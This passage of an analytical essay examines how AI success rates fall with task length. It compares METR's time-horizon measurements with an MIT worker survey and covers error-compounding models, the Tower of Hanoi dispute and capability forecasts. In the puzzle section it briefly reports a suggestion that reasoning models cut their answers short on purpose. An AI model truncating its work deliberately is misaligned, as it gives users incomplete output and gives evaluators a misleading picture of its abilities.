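The larger suite soon had too few long tasks to give reliable measurements at the top of its range. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for much longer tasks, and in May METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Cotra, only 19 software engineering tasks had estimated durations of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

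On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A year earlier, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was a little under five hours. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

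METR counts a working month as 167 hours, just over two doublings from a 40-hour week. At the current rate, those doublings would take about seven and a half months. The horizon would then reach a working month well before mid-2028, the early end of the range that Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025.

If the common slope of −1.9 also holds for these longer tasks, a model with a 40-hour horizon would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about seven and a half hours. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason to expect new, longer tasks to follow the same line. The curve could be unusually flat or steep beyond 30 hours. The durations of the added tasks are also estimates, and past estimates have been less accurate than measured times.

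The update's other main result is that models did poorly on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers at once. Work such as choosing a research direction is much harder to check, because success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. A working-week horizon on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence of how models would do on a week of work that consists mainly of such choices.

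### Can the human times be trusted?

The sharpest criticism of METR's method is that its human task times are too unreliable to support any meaningful conclusion, as Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original HCAST durations rest on about three successful attempts per task. METR also paid testers by the hour, which rewards slow work. It offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the largest one.

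Direct evidence shows that the times are too long for people who know the work. When METR tried models on problems from its own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers. Someone familiar with a project might therefore finish a task rated at five hours in less than an hour.

METR did not comment for Witkin's article, but its January note, by one of the 2025 paper's main authors, covers much of the same ground. The author agrees that top engineers would be faster and that individual time horizons are imprecise; he could not say whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But he stands by the trend because the tasks differ in duration by a factor of about 10,000, so even sizeable timing errors should have little effect on the doubling time. If the doubling time is seven months, horizons that are ten times too long would make the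 forecast date for any given horizon about two years too early.

Witkin responds that the errors may not be the same for all tasks. A real expert couldn't finish the very short tasks much faster, but might finish many of the "long" ones quickly. If so, the horizon has grown more slowly than METR reports.

Correcting for this objection would make the slope steeper, though. Suppose METR has the right durations for ten-minute tasks but lists some tasks as taking 1,000 minutes when an expert would need only 200. The same drop in success would then happen over a 20-fold range of durations instead of 100-fold, and a slope of −1.9 would become −2.9. Witkin's objection would therefore weaken the case for very fast progress but strengthen the contrast with the survey.

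Errors in the measured times for short tasks would have the opposite effect. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Without this overhead, the times for short tasks would be shorter, which would widen the range of task lengths and flatten the curve. The overhead may also help explain why duration predicts so little between two and 30 minutes.

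An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), later tested part of the dispute. It carried the uncertainty in the human task times through to the final results, which METR had not done. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

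This supports METR's view of the trend and Witkin's point that individual horizons are imprecise, but it does not settle whether the errors grow with task duration. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, that could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. The January note acknowledges a related problem, which is that most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

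### Are the tasks like real work?

Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. About a third of the original HCAST task families that he could identify had public solutions, which may have ended up in the models' training data. METR counts about 15% of tasks in the January 2026 suite as public. Without those tasks, most models' 50% horizons change by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, mainly because it did so well on the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Removing the public tasks makes the slope slightly steeper, so leaked answers do not explain why METR's curve is steep.

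The selection of tasks could explain some of the steepness. Like most makers of AI tests, METR mainly creates tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, and it concedes that this could bias the results. If task designers leave out long tasks that models can already do, the remaining long tasks will be harder than ordinary work of the same length, and the curve will fall more steeply than it would for a random sample of programmers' work.

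The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Few penalize a single mistake, and none require working with other people. METR scored the original tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, and none of the models it tested in 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. METR acknowledges the gap and adds that performance also drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Neither finding shows whether the slope would be different on messy work, because lower success at every duration would shift the curve down without making it steeper.

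METR has tried the same method outside software. It reports time horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. On video-understanding tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian note, METR found only a weak correlation between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it. This pattern is closer to the MIT survey's than to METR's results on software.

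## Why does success fall with task length, and why so much less in the worker survey?

The usual explanation for the fall is that errors compound. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, each step depends on the ones before it, and a model gets each step right with probability *q*. If one wrong step spoils the result, then

success rate = *q*^*n*

| Number of steps | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step |
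| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% makes little difference to ten-step tasks, but it takes 100-step tasks from mostly failed to mostly done. Mertens and colleagues give this as the reasoning behind the crashing wave view. However, the formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that models never repair a mistake. It also requires knowing the number of steps, which is specified for hardly any professional task.

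### Failure per minute of human work

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the counting problem by using human time instead of steps. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed that a model runs the same risk of failing in every minute a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this risk the hazard. A constant hazard gives each model a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

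success rate = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

where *t* is again the task duration and *h* the 50% time horizon. A model with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling a task's duration always squares the success rate.

If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be about a third as long and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But other models deviate in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the real curves are flatter than a constant hazard predicts.

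People deviated much more from a constant hazard. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the curve might just reflect a mix of people of different ability.

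In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which has one extra parameter:

success rate = (1/2)^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life curve. The hazard falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The next table shows what each curve implies for a hypothetical model or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

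| Curve | 6-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 10-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 (AI models) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| Straight line in log-odds, slope −1.9 (METR) | 87% | 50% | 13% |
| Straight line in log-odds, slope −0.27 (survey) | 57% | 50% | 43% |

METR's data can't show whether the Weibull curve or METR's straight line fits AI models better, because the two differ mainly at the extremes. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on the straight line. The survey's curve is far flatter than all the others, including the one for people.

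### Why a falling curve reveals little about a single task

Ord took the low values of *k* to mean that a model's risk of failure declines as it works through a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that this doesn't follow, because the short and long tasks on the curve are different tasks.

If a model had a half-life of one minute on the hard half of tasks and 1,000 hours on the easy half, it would fail nearly every hard task that takes ten minutes or more and complete nearly every easy one. Its overall success rate would be about 50% on ten-minute tasks and still about 47% on 100-hour tasks. The curve would be almost flat even though the hazard within each task is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that whenever the slope is −2.3 or flatter, some mixture of constant-hazard tasks reproduces METR's type of curve exactly.

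The survey's slope is well within that range, and a mixture is also the more believable explanation for it. If all the survey's assignments followed one Weibull curve, *k* would have to be about 0.09. More than half of the total risk in a ten-hour task would then fall within the first 36 seconds of human work, and it is hard to think of an office task like that. It is more likely that models handle some assignments well and others badly at every duration. This would also explain why duration predicts so poorly whether a particular answer in the survey passes.

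### Noticing and repairing mistakes

A model that catches and fixes half of its errors effectively halves its error rate. If it gets 99% of steps right at the first try, its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37% to 61%. If it catches nine errors in ten, its success rate rises to 90%. But catching the same share of errors at every task length only lengthens the half-life, which shifts the curve to the right and leaves it just as steep. To flatten the curve, the model would have to catch a larger share of its errors on longer tasks. That could happen in programming, where a program that won't run can reveal a mistake made hours earlier.

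Models have become better at adapting to their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read about 30 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and about as many by a newer model, and found that the newer one adapted much more often instead of repeating actions that had already failed. This probably helps explain why time horizons have grown.

The chance to correct mistakes can't explain why the survey's curve is flatter than METR's. METR's models could test and correct their work, while the survey's models got no feedback. If this were the main influence on the slope, METR's curve should be flatter.

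### The dispute over collapsing puzzles

Some of the steepest declines come from puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. They ran each model 25 times at each size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

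All the reasoning models tested, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, became gradually less accurate as the planning problems grew, then solved none beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

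Compounding errors alone would produce much of this pattern. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles (31 moves), 28% of seven-disk puzzles (127 moves) and 0.6% of nine-disk puzzles (511 moves). A constant 1% error rate therefore looks like a collapse on a graph of success against number of disks. Compounding doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

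In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment instead. Lawsen credits Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing. The reply's three main objections are not equally strong.

The clearest error is in a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the scoring counted every attempt at it as a failure, so those results are not evidence of a collapse.

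Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space. At about ten tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) per move, Lawsen estimated that limits of 64,000 and 100,000 tokens leave room for solutions with 12 or 13 disks. But Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed before nine disks, well within these limits. Lawsen suggested that these models cut their answers short on purpose, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". This may account for some of the failures, but we can't tell how many from one quotation.

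Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. This suggests the models knew the method, but the test didn't measure whether they could carry out every move themselves without a mistake.

A model that can write and run code can replace tens of thousands of dependent steps with a few lines. The number of steps therefore depends on the tools as well as the task, and work that takes a person days may take a model only a few steps. Lawsen adds that length is a poor measure of difficulty even without tools, since every move in the Tower of Hanoi follows a simple rule, while much shorter block-stacking puzzles require search.

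### Later tests of long execution

Two studies from autumn 2026 directly measured what happens as a chain of steps gets longer. Both used small or older models, so their success rates are no guide to what the leading models can do now, but they show how failures build up.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports 10,664 attempts by nine models on four artificial tasks. Of three candidate curves, the compounding formula fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Most of the other eight looked like a capability cliff. In the task that required tools, the model had to follow a hidden chain of links, looking up each one to find the next. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with four links and succeeded 87% of the time with eight. With 16 links it succeeded only 13% of the time, whereas compounding would predict about 76%.

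Part of the reason may be that errors made further errors more likely. On the long tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of an attempt to 44% in the last third, and models rarely recovered after a mistake. (Mittal also projects success rates for well-known tests of AI agents, but these don't follow from the formula. With the average reliability of 61% per step, eight steps would succeed 2% of the time, and the paper gives 42%.)

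Zhao found another reason why long tasks can be harder than the sum of their steps. A model can do worse on the same early steps when more steps follow. In the test, the model started from a given number and repeatedly multiplied by the next number in one list and added the next number in another, for either 24 or 48 steps. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

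A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, did worse in the same way on chains of 96 steps. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

If professional tasks behave like this, longer ones have more steps and each step is also more likely to fail. This effect had little chance to appear in the survey, because the prompts were about 150 words long whether the task would take a person five minutes or a week.

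### What the slope means in the MIT derivation

Mertens and colleagues offer a theory that connects dependent steps to the slope. It assumes that the number of steps that must all go right grows as a power of task duration *T*:

dependent steps = constant × *T*^γ

If γ is 1, a task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many dependent steps. If γ is 0.25, it has only 1.8 times as many. The theory also assumes that a model gets through some number of steps before its first fatal error, and that this number varies between attempts, with a spread of σ on a logarithmic scale. An attempt succeeds if the model gets through at least as many steps as the task requires. With a suitable bell-shaped distribution for the variation, the result is a straight line in log-odds with

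slope = −γ/σ

A better model gets through more steps, which shifts the curve without changing its slope. Mertens and colleagues mostly interpret a flat slope as a low γ, meaning that longer tasks have few extra dependent steps. Their reading is plausible for much office work. A long report may have ten sections that barely depend on each other, so a mistake in one leaves the rest usable. In a program, by contrast, a bug in one part can break the whole thing.

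But a large σ also flattens the curve. If dependent steps did grow in proportion to duration in the survey, σ would have to be about 3.7. One attempt in ten would then break down before a hundred-millionth of the typical number of steps. That would be absurd if σ described only steps, but it also reflects everything else that makes success vary, such as the topic, the clarity of the assignment and the scorer's taste. The slope alone can't separate these influences from the number of dependent steps, and Mertens and colleagues didn't count the steps in their assignments. They describe the theory as one possible justification for their curve and don't rely on it for their results.

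### How large the gap is

Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope in METR's original 2025 data and got −1.08, four times as steep as the −0.27 in their own survey. The table compares the success rates that the two slopes imply, assuming a 67% success rate on 15-minute tasks, as in the survey.

| Curve | Slope | Success rate on 10-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker survey | −0.27 | 57% |
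| METR's original data, MIT estimate | −1.08 | 26% |
| Typical single model in METR's data | −1.9 | 9% |

The MIT estimate for METR's data is flatter than the curves for the individual models METR tested, probably because it combines weak and strong models. Suppose one model has a time horizon of a minute and another has one of an hour, and both their curves have a slope of −1.9. Their average success rate falls with a slope of only about −1.2.

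The curves of individual models may be even steeper than −1.9. Zhao's fits to METR's original data give −2.5 for OpenAI's o3 and −2.6 for GPT-5. METR calculated its horizons from that period with a slightly faulty fitting method that made every curve a little too flat, which it corrected in March 2026. For a single model, the gap between METR's tasks and the survey is therefore at least sevenfold, so fourfold is a cautious estimate.

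### Explanations the MIT researchers tested

METR's shortest tasks account for only a small part of the gap between the two slopes. Some take a few seconds, and good models almost never fail on them, while the survey has nothing as simple. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope changed from −1.08 to −0.99, which closes about a ninth of the gap.

Combining 41 models doesn't explain why the survey's curve is so much flatter than METR's, though combining models does seem to flatten METR's curve. With few exceptions, curves fitted to each model in the survey separately were no steeper than the combined one, and even the steepest were much flatter than METR's. Careless scoring doesn't explain the gap either, since the slope was nearly the same for participants who passed all four attention checks (−0.267) and those who failed one (−0.272).

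Errors in the workers' estimates of task duration are harder to rule out. To see how much error it would take to flatten the curve this far, Mertens and colleagues started from METR's slope and added random errors to the survey's durations until the slope fell to −0.27. The median error had to reach a factor of 5.5, which means workers would have to estimate half of all one-hour tasks at under 11 minutes or over five and a half hours. The researchers consider errors that large implausible.

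However, their simulation treats the reported durations as exact and adds errors on top. The reported durations already contain the workers' errors, so the true durations are probably less spread out. A tenth of the assignments had estimates of half an hour or less, and a tenth had estimates of 25 hours or more. With that spread, a median error of about 2.4 would be enough to turn −1.08 into −0.27, by a rough calculation.

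That is not far above the median error for METR's own experts, which METR's model of their estimates implies is a factor of about two. If the survey's workers were as accurate as those experts, the true slope would be about −0.5. Such errors flatten METR's curve too, but less, because its tasks cover a much wider range of durations. Errors in duration could explain a substantial part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

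Mertens and colleagues also compared time estimates that workers gave before and after they saw the AI's answers, and the slope hardly changed. The answers therefore probably didn't influence the estimates, but checking whether the estimates were right would require timing people doing the assignments.

### Is it the kind of work?

Mertens and colleagues think the most important difference may be the type of task. METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with a definite solution, such as finding a subtle bug, while many of the survey's assignments have no single right answer. Mertens and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but their results for separate occupations provide some evidence about it.

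The field of work explains very little of the difference in steepness. The survey's computer and mathematical occupations have a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the average, and with 5,755 scores the estimate is fairly precise. The slope for architecture and engineering is −0.34. So programmers' tasks also have a flat curve when the model writes a short answer and a programmer judges it by reading. METR notes that price didn't predict success on the freelance programming jobs in SWE-Lancer, which suggests that the curve isn't always steep even when the model has to produce working software.

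The gap must then come mostly from how the two groups build and score their tasks. In METR's tasks, models have to carry out the work and pass a test, while in the survey they only have to write a short text that satisfies a person.

### Missing steps and lenient scores

A 150-word assignment may leave out most of the dependent steps that make a long task long. In one example from the paper, a computer administrator has to train 25 staff to use a new login system, a new VPN (a secure connection to the office network) and new file storage. The training must include a live session with exercises, a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The model only had to describe the session, but in a real company someone would also have to set up the exercises and check that every instruction works, since one wrong setting could lock staff out.

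The paper presents one answer to this assignment as good. The answer has a sensible timetable, specific instructions and help for a visually impaired participant, but it doesn't include the guide or the quiz. It only tells the trainer to provide a link to them. The answer would have failed an automatic check for those two items.

Mertens and colleagues worried that the word limit might have hurt performance on long tasks, which would have made the curve steeper. They add that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely had much effect. But the short answers may also mean that the assignments didn't require much more work for longer tasks. In the MIT theory, γ would then be low because of how the researchers wrote the assignments, and the real jobs could still have many dependent steps.

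The people scoring the answers may also have been more lenient on long tasks, where flaws are harder to spot. Equal leniency on all tasks can't explain the flat curve, because the curve stays flat at higher passing scores.

Participants would have to be much more lenient on longer tasks for leniency alone to explain the gap. If METR's slope of −1.08 were the true one and participants scored 15-minute tasks correctly, they would have to pass about 42% of the ten-hour answers that should fail. Mertens and colleagues report no test of whether leniency rose with task length, or of whether their assignments left out steps that depend on earlier ones.

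They also tested whether each of the other explanations could close the whole gap alone, although several could be at work together. If errors in duration already hide a slope of about −0.5, participants would only have to accept a little over a quarter of the bad answers on ten-hour tasks to hide a slope of −1.08.

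## How quickly would a task go from failure to success under each reading?

METR's success rates fall about seven times as steeply with task length as the survey's, but the speed of change also depends on how quickly the curve shifts toward longer tasks. For tasks of a given length, the average success rate would take about ten years to climb from 10% to 90% on the survey's figures, and between two and eight years on METR's, depending on the slope and doubling time used.

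### Ten years at the survey's pace

Mertens and colleagues estimated the pace of progress from the leading models alone, using 31,596 of the scores. Their equation for minimally sufficient work is

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(task duration in minutes) + 0.411 × (years from January 2023 to the model's release)

A model released one year later therefore has log-odds of success 0.411 higher, whether the task takes five minutes or a week. As in the first version of the paper, the researchers found no reliable sign that the gain varies with task length.

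Raising the success rate on a task from 10% to 90% takes its log-odds from −2.2 to 2.2, a gain of 4.39. At 0.411 a year, that takes 10.7 years, or between about 10 and 12 years given the standard error of the yearly gain. A larger worry is that the trend rests on six quarters of releases.

In a year, the success rate rises by about ten percentage points for task lengths where it starts at 50%, by four where it starts at 10%, and by three where it starts at 90%.

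Nobody has observed the full rise from failure to success. The data cover the middle, and both ends are extrapolated. At the start of the trend, the fitted success rates on nearly all the survey's tasks were between 44% and 67%. For ten-hour tasks, the equation gives a success rate of 50% at the start of 2024 and 90% in spring 2029, but it also gives 10% in 2018, when no language model could have attempted such a task.

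Careless scoring may also make progress look slower than it is. Across all 41 models, scores from participants who passed every attention check imply a gain of 0.414 a year, compared with 0.336 for those who failed one check. A task would take 10.6 years to go from failure to success at the first rate and 13 years at the second.

### Why the survey reports two very different speeds

The MIT paper gives a doubling time of 2.7 months and finds that failure rates take 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Both figures come from the same gain of 0.411 a year.

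In the standard curve, the log-odds of success are *b* × (log₁₀ *h* − log₁₀ *t*), with *b* the size of the slope. For a task of fixed length *t*, only the 50% horizon *h* changes from one release to the next. Doubling *h* adds log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, to log₁₀ *h*, so it adds 0.301 × *b* to the log-odds. If the horizon doubles every *D* years, there are 1/*D* doublings in a year, and

yearly gain in log-odds = 0.301 × *b* ÷ *D*

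In the survey, *b* is 0.308, so doubling the horizon adds only 0.093 to the log-odds of success. Models gain 0.411 in log-odds a year, so the horizon doubles every 2.7 months. But each doubling raises the success rate by at most 2.3 percentage points, compared with up to 14 percentage points on a METR curve with a slope of −1.9.

The failure rate falls at a speed that depends on the current success rate:

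halving time of the failure rate ≈ 0.693 ÷ (yearly gain × success rate)

With a gain of 0.411, this comes to 2.2 years at a 77% success rate, which is typical of five-minute tasks late in the survey period, and 2.8 years at a 61% success rate, which is typical of 24-hour tasks in the same period.

The doubling time is shorter at stricter standards than at the lowest one, but failure rates take longer to halve. The doubling time is 2.4 months for average-worker quality and 1.6 months for superior quality. Failure rates halve in 2.3 to 3.1 years for average quality and 3.2 to 4.5 years for superior quality. The paper describes progress as even faster at these stricter standards, but this is true only of the doubling times.

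Errors in the workers' time estimates are another reason to distrust the 2.7-month doubling time. They flatten the slope but hardly affect the yearly gain, because release dates are known exactly. With the same yearly gain, the doubling time would be 4.4 months if the true slope were −0.5, and 9.5 months if it were METR's original −1.08.

The doubling time still shows how far long tasks lag behind short ones. A hundredfold difference in duration is 6.6 doublings, so ten-hour tasks reach any given success rate 6.6 doubling times after six-minute tasks do, whatever the slope. That lag is 18 months in the survey. On METR's tasks, it is almost four years at the original doubling time of seven months and two years at the recent one of 3.6 months.

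### Two to eight years on METR's tasks

The same formula, applied to METR's slopes and doubling times, gives the number of years it takes for average success on tasks of a given length to rise from 10% to 90%. These times are calculated from published figures, and neither METR nor the MIT researchers measured them. The calculation doesn't describe the path of any single task.

| Slope | Where the slope comes from | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
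| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.08 | MIT estimate from METR's original data | 7.9 years | 4.1 years |
| −1.4 | Claude Opus 4.6, standard fit | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| −1.9 | GPT-5's published horizons, and METR's common slope | 4.5 years | 2.3 years |
| −2.5 | Zhao's fit for o3 | 3.4 years | 1.8 years |

The −1.9 row is the best guide, since the first two slopes are probably too flat for a single model. At the recent pace, METR's tasks go from mostly failed to mostly done more than four times as fast as the survey's. This is less than the six- or sevenfold difference in slope because the survey's doubling time is shorter.

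Suppose the 50% horizon reached 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, and the slope is −1.9. The table compares the resulting dates for ten-hour software tasks with the dates from the survey's equation.

| Average success on ten-hour tasks | Survey | METR's tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2018 (extrapolated) | early 2025 |
| 50% | start of 2024 | spring 2026 |
| 90% | spring 2029 | mid-2027 |
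| 98% | mid-2033 | spring 2028 |

METR's measurements roughly agree with the early dates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and the calculation gives a 10% success rate on ten-hour tasks when the horizon is 42 minutes. The later dates are much less certain, particularly the one for 98%.

By these figures, success rates on METR's tasks rise quickly, but over many releases. The invented Model A went from 10% to 50% on ten-hour tasks in a single release. At METR's recent pace, the same increase takes about 14 months, or five to six releases if a company releases a model every two and a half months, as Anthropic did between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The horizon would have to double about every seven weeks for the success rate to go from 10% to 90% in one year.

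The calculation assumes that a tenfold increase in duration makes tasks harder by the same amount at every length. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays flat between two and 30 minutes, so success rates on tasks of that length would have risen more slowly than the formula implies.

### The projection for 2030

Mertens and colleagues extended their equation to 2030 and projected that leading models will succeed on most of the survey's tasks 88% to 97% of the time. In spring 2024, the fitted success rates were 67% on the shortest tasks (about six minutes), 57% on typical ones and 44% on the longest (about five days). Adding 0.411 a year to the log-odds of success raises these rates to about 95%, 93% and 89% by the start of 2030.

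At stricter standards, the projected success rates are 85% to 96% for average-worker quality and 78% to 91% for superior quality. The last few percentage points come slowly because each year still adds only 0.411 to the log-odds. The researchers suggest that near-perfect success at average-worker quality might come by 2035, but this is much more uncertain.

The researchers call these projections an upper bound because they expect progress to slow. Developers have already increased the computing power behind leading models by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. The researchers also cite physical limits on better chips and signs that algorithms are improving more slowly. All three are reasons to expect less than 0.411 a year. But the equation has no term for AI speeding up AI research, so the projections would be too low if that effect outweighed the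 other three.

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates, where the survey has little data. The researchers repeated the projection with a Weibull curve and got similar results. But both projections assume that the trend of 2024 and 2025 continues unchanged, so their agreement doesn't show that it will.

### Forecasts with a different growth curve

An exponential trend in the time horizon is also an assumption. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to METR's data on 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was about a twelfth that of METR's exponential curve.

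That comparison favours the S-curve. The S-curve has one more adjustable parameter than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise squared errors in the horizon itself, which depend mostly on the few newest models. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts the same for an old model as for a new one. METR also rejects S-curves on the grounds that the data cover only the early, rising part. Small differences in that part can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

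Later models have exceeded this curve's ceiling. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best horizons around June 2025 were 1.5 to 2 hours, so the ceiling is about 3 to 4 hours. Opus 4.6 came out eight months later, and even the low end of the confidence interval Cotra gives for its horizon is 5.3 hours. If the horizon had levelled off at 3.5 hours with a slope of −1.9, success on 10-hour tasks would have stopped rising at about 30%.

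Ge and colleagues also proposed that a model's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the base language model and one for training it to reason before it answers, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing rapidly until the last curve passes its inflection point, after which the product levels off.

On this account, the long exponential trend came from one technology taking over as another slowed, so it will last only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. Ge and colleagues' fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. METR's November figures show tenfold yearly growth and no slowdown yet, but the general argument doesn't depend on those dates. Ge and colleagues also find continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are.

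The horizon could also grow faster than exponentially, and METR's January note mentions an argument that it eventually must. An AI that outperformed people at work of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon would become infinite after three years.

An acceleration like that has little effect on how long the success rate at a given task length takes to rise from 10% to 90%. With a slope of −1.9, the rise takes 7.7 doublings, which would last 20 months instead of 28. But the acceleration greatly changes forecasts for very long tasks. According to the January note, changing only the setting for accelerating growth in one well-known forecasting model can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050.

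The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built that model and defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In spring 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was a new estimate of the doubling time, four months instead of five and a half. Another was that Kokotajlo now judged the required 80% horizon to be one year instead of three.

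Two of these inputs, the required horizon and the degree of acceleration, are largely matters of opinion. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described it as unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts still differed widely. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that an Automated Coder would exist by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach that confidence until October 2070.

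### How many years of warning?

Mertens and colleagues expect there to be several years to adapt, because they think AI is unlikely to go from performing a narrow set of tasks badly to outperforming workers within a year. The survey's equation supports this for the tasks it covers, since the rise from 60% to 90% success takes 4.4 years. METR's figures imply a faster change, over two to three years, which is still more than a year but is short for retraining a workforce or passing a law.

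The researchers contrast their results with faster scenarios such as AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In that scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027.

Its early forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. A commenter on tdo's post about GPT-5 pointed out that one of its curves put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached only about 70 minutes in February 2026. That month, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which would move the change to between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, their group's estimate had risen to 70–90%.

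In November the group forecast much faster progress than before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

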